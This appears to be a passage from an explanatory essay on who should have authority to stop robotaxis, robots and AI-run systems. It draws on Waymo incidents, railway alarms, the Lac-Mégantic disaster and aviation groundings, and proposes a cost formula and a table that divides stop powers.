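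Waymo described both safety recalls as voluntary and as standard steps in refining its technology. It also says that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That could be true even if the cars perform poorly in the rare situations where police or road workers override the usual rules.

The officers at the roadblock could see the danger and had the authority to stop the car. But their order could reach it only through its sensors and the software that interpreted them, so they had no independent stop path and had to use their own vehicle as a barrier. The software probably misinterpreted an unusual scene. Nothing in the reports suggests that it recognised an order and disregarded it.

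Letting police stop the car by radio would avoid such misreadings, but the car would have to check who sent the order, since forged stop orders have already fooled language models. Hand signals raise the same problem. Hogan asks what should happen if the person waving a robotaxi through a red light isn't a police officer. On a city street, wrongly staying put usually does less harm than wrongly driving off, so a car could halt for any plausible signal and require stronger evidence before moving again.

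The regulator could take every Waymo car off California's freeways at once, but it acted only after repeated incidents. The first eight occurred roughly once every four or five days. At that rate, another month of deliberation would have meant six or seven more incidents. The ban still allowed the cars to drive on city streets.

Somebody must also decide when the cars may return to service, but Perez found no AI law or policy that settles who may authorise this and on what evidence. Aviation has clearer rules. In March 2019, the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes, before anyone had established their cause, but let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing. When it lifted the ban in 2020, each aircraft still needed specified corrections before it could fly again. The incidents that followed Waymo's return to freeways in the summer are a good reason to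 set similar conditions for its next return.

### Wide or narrow authority

Giving more people the power to stop a robot means fewer missed stops but more wrongful ones. Let r be the number of real emergencies a year, m the share in which nobody stops the robot in time, and H the average harm when that happens. Let w be the number of wrongful stops a year and C the cost of each. The expected yearly cost is:

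rmH + wC

Suppose the patrol robot has two emergencies a year. If only the guard can stop it, half of the emergencies go unstopped and the guard makes one wrongful stop a year. If the robot also has a red button on its casing, only a tenth go unstopped, but passers-by press it needlessly 50 times a year. The button prevents 0.8 missed stops a year and adds 49 wrongful ones, so it is worth having if the harm of a missed stop (H) is more than about 61 times the harm of a wrongful one (C). If a wrongful stop loses ten minutes of patrol, a missed stop has to be worse than losing about ten hours of patrol, as running over a pedestrian clearly is.

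The same calculation can favour limiting who may order a robotaxi to stop in a fast lane, where C includes the risk of a crash like those reported after the Wuhan halt.

Wrongful stops can be common. The British train operator Greater Anglia recorded 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, an average of about 19 minutes per use. Railways have kept the alarms but limited what they do. On current British trains, pulling the alarm at a platform applies the brakes. Between stations, it alerts the driver, who can continue to a place where passengers can get out safely.

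Passengers also need to know that somebody has received the alarm. At Holland Park station on the London Underground in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm but saw little or no response. About thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. A robotaxi could have a similar alarm button that halts the car on a quiet street but calls the operator on a motorway. The car would have to confirm at once that the call had got through.

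People can also cause harm by stopping a machine without knowing what depends on it. In July 2013, firefighters in Nantes, Quebec, shut down a burning locomotive on a parked oil train. No other locomotive was running to supply the air brakes, and the train's driver had applied too few hand brakes. The air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled down to Lac-Mégantic, where it derailed and killed 47 people. Restricting who could shut down the engine would not have solved the problem, because the firefighters were following the railway's instructions. The train needed brakes that would hold after the engine was shut down, as would a robot stopped on a slope.

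Perez proposes that any physical equipment controlled by an AI agent have a clearly marked manual control that anyone present could use to start a safe stop, without a password or technical knowledge. This suits a patrol robot, but on a drone or a walking robot, the control would have to start a landing or a controlled sit-down instead of cutting the power.

Authority to stop a whole fleet or industry should be narrower, because one mistaken order affects every machine. After the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A court blocked the order for treating every rig as equally dangerous, but the government issued another to the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Perez suggests that emergency orders to the companies that host and run AI systems name the activity they stop, give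 reasons and set conditions for resuming it. Each order would expire unless the issuing authority showed again that it was necessary.

For robots, the following division would match each person's power to what they are likely to know.

| Who | What they could stop | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander | One robot within reach, where halting is safe | Danger they can see |
| Police officer | Any robot at the scene | Their own judgement, with an order the robot can verify |
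| Operator | Any of its own robots | Telemetry, an alarm or a call from a bystander |
| Maker | Every robot with the same defect | A pattern in reports from several operators |
| Regulator | A type of robot or a type of use | Repeated or serious incidents, even before anyone knows the cause |

The maker usually knows the most about a defect but may also lose the most from a stop. Operators should therefore report serious incidents to the regulator and the maker at the same time, as Perez recommends. The AI Act requires them to inform the maker first.
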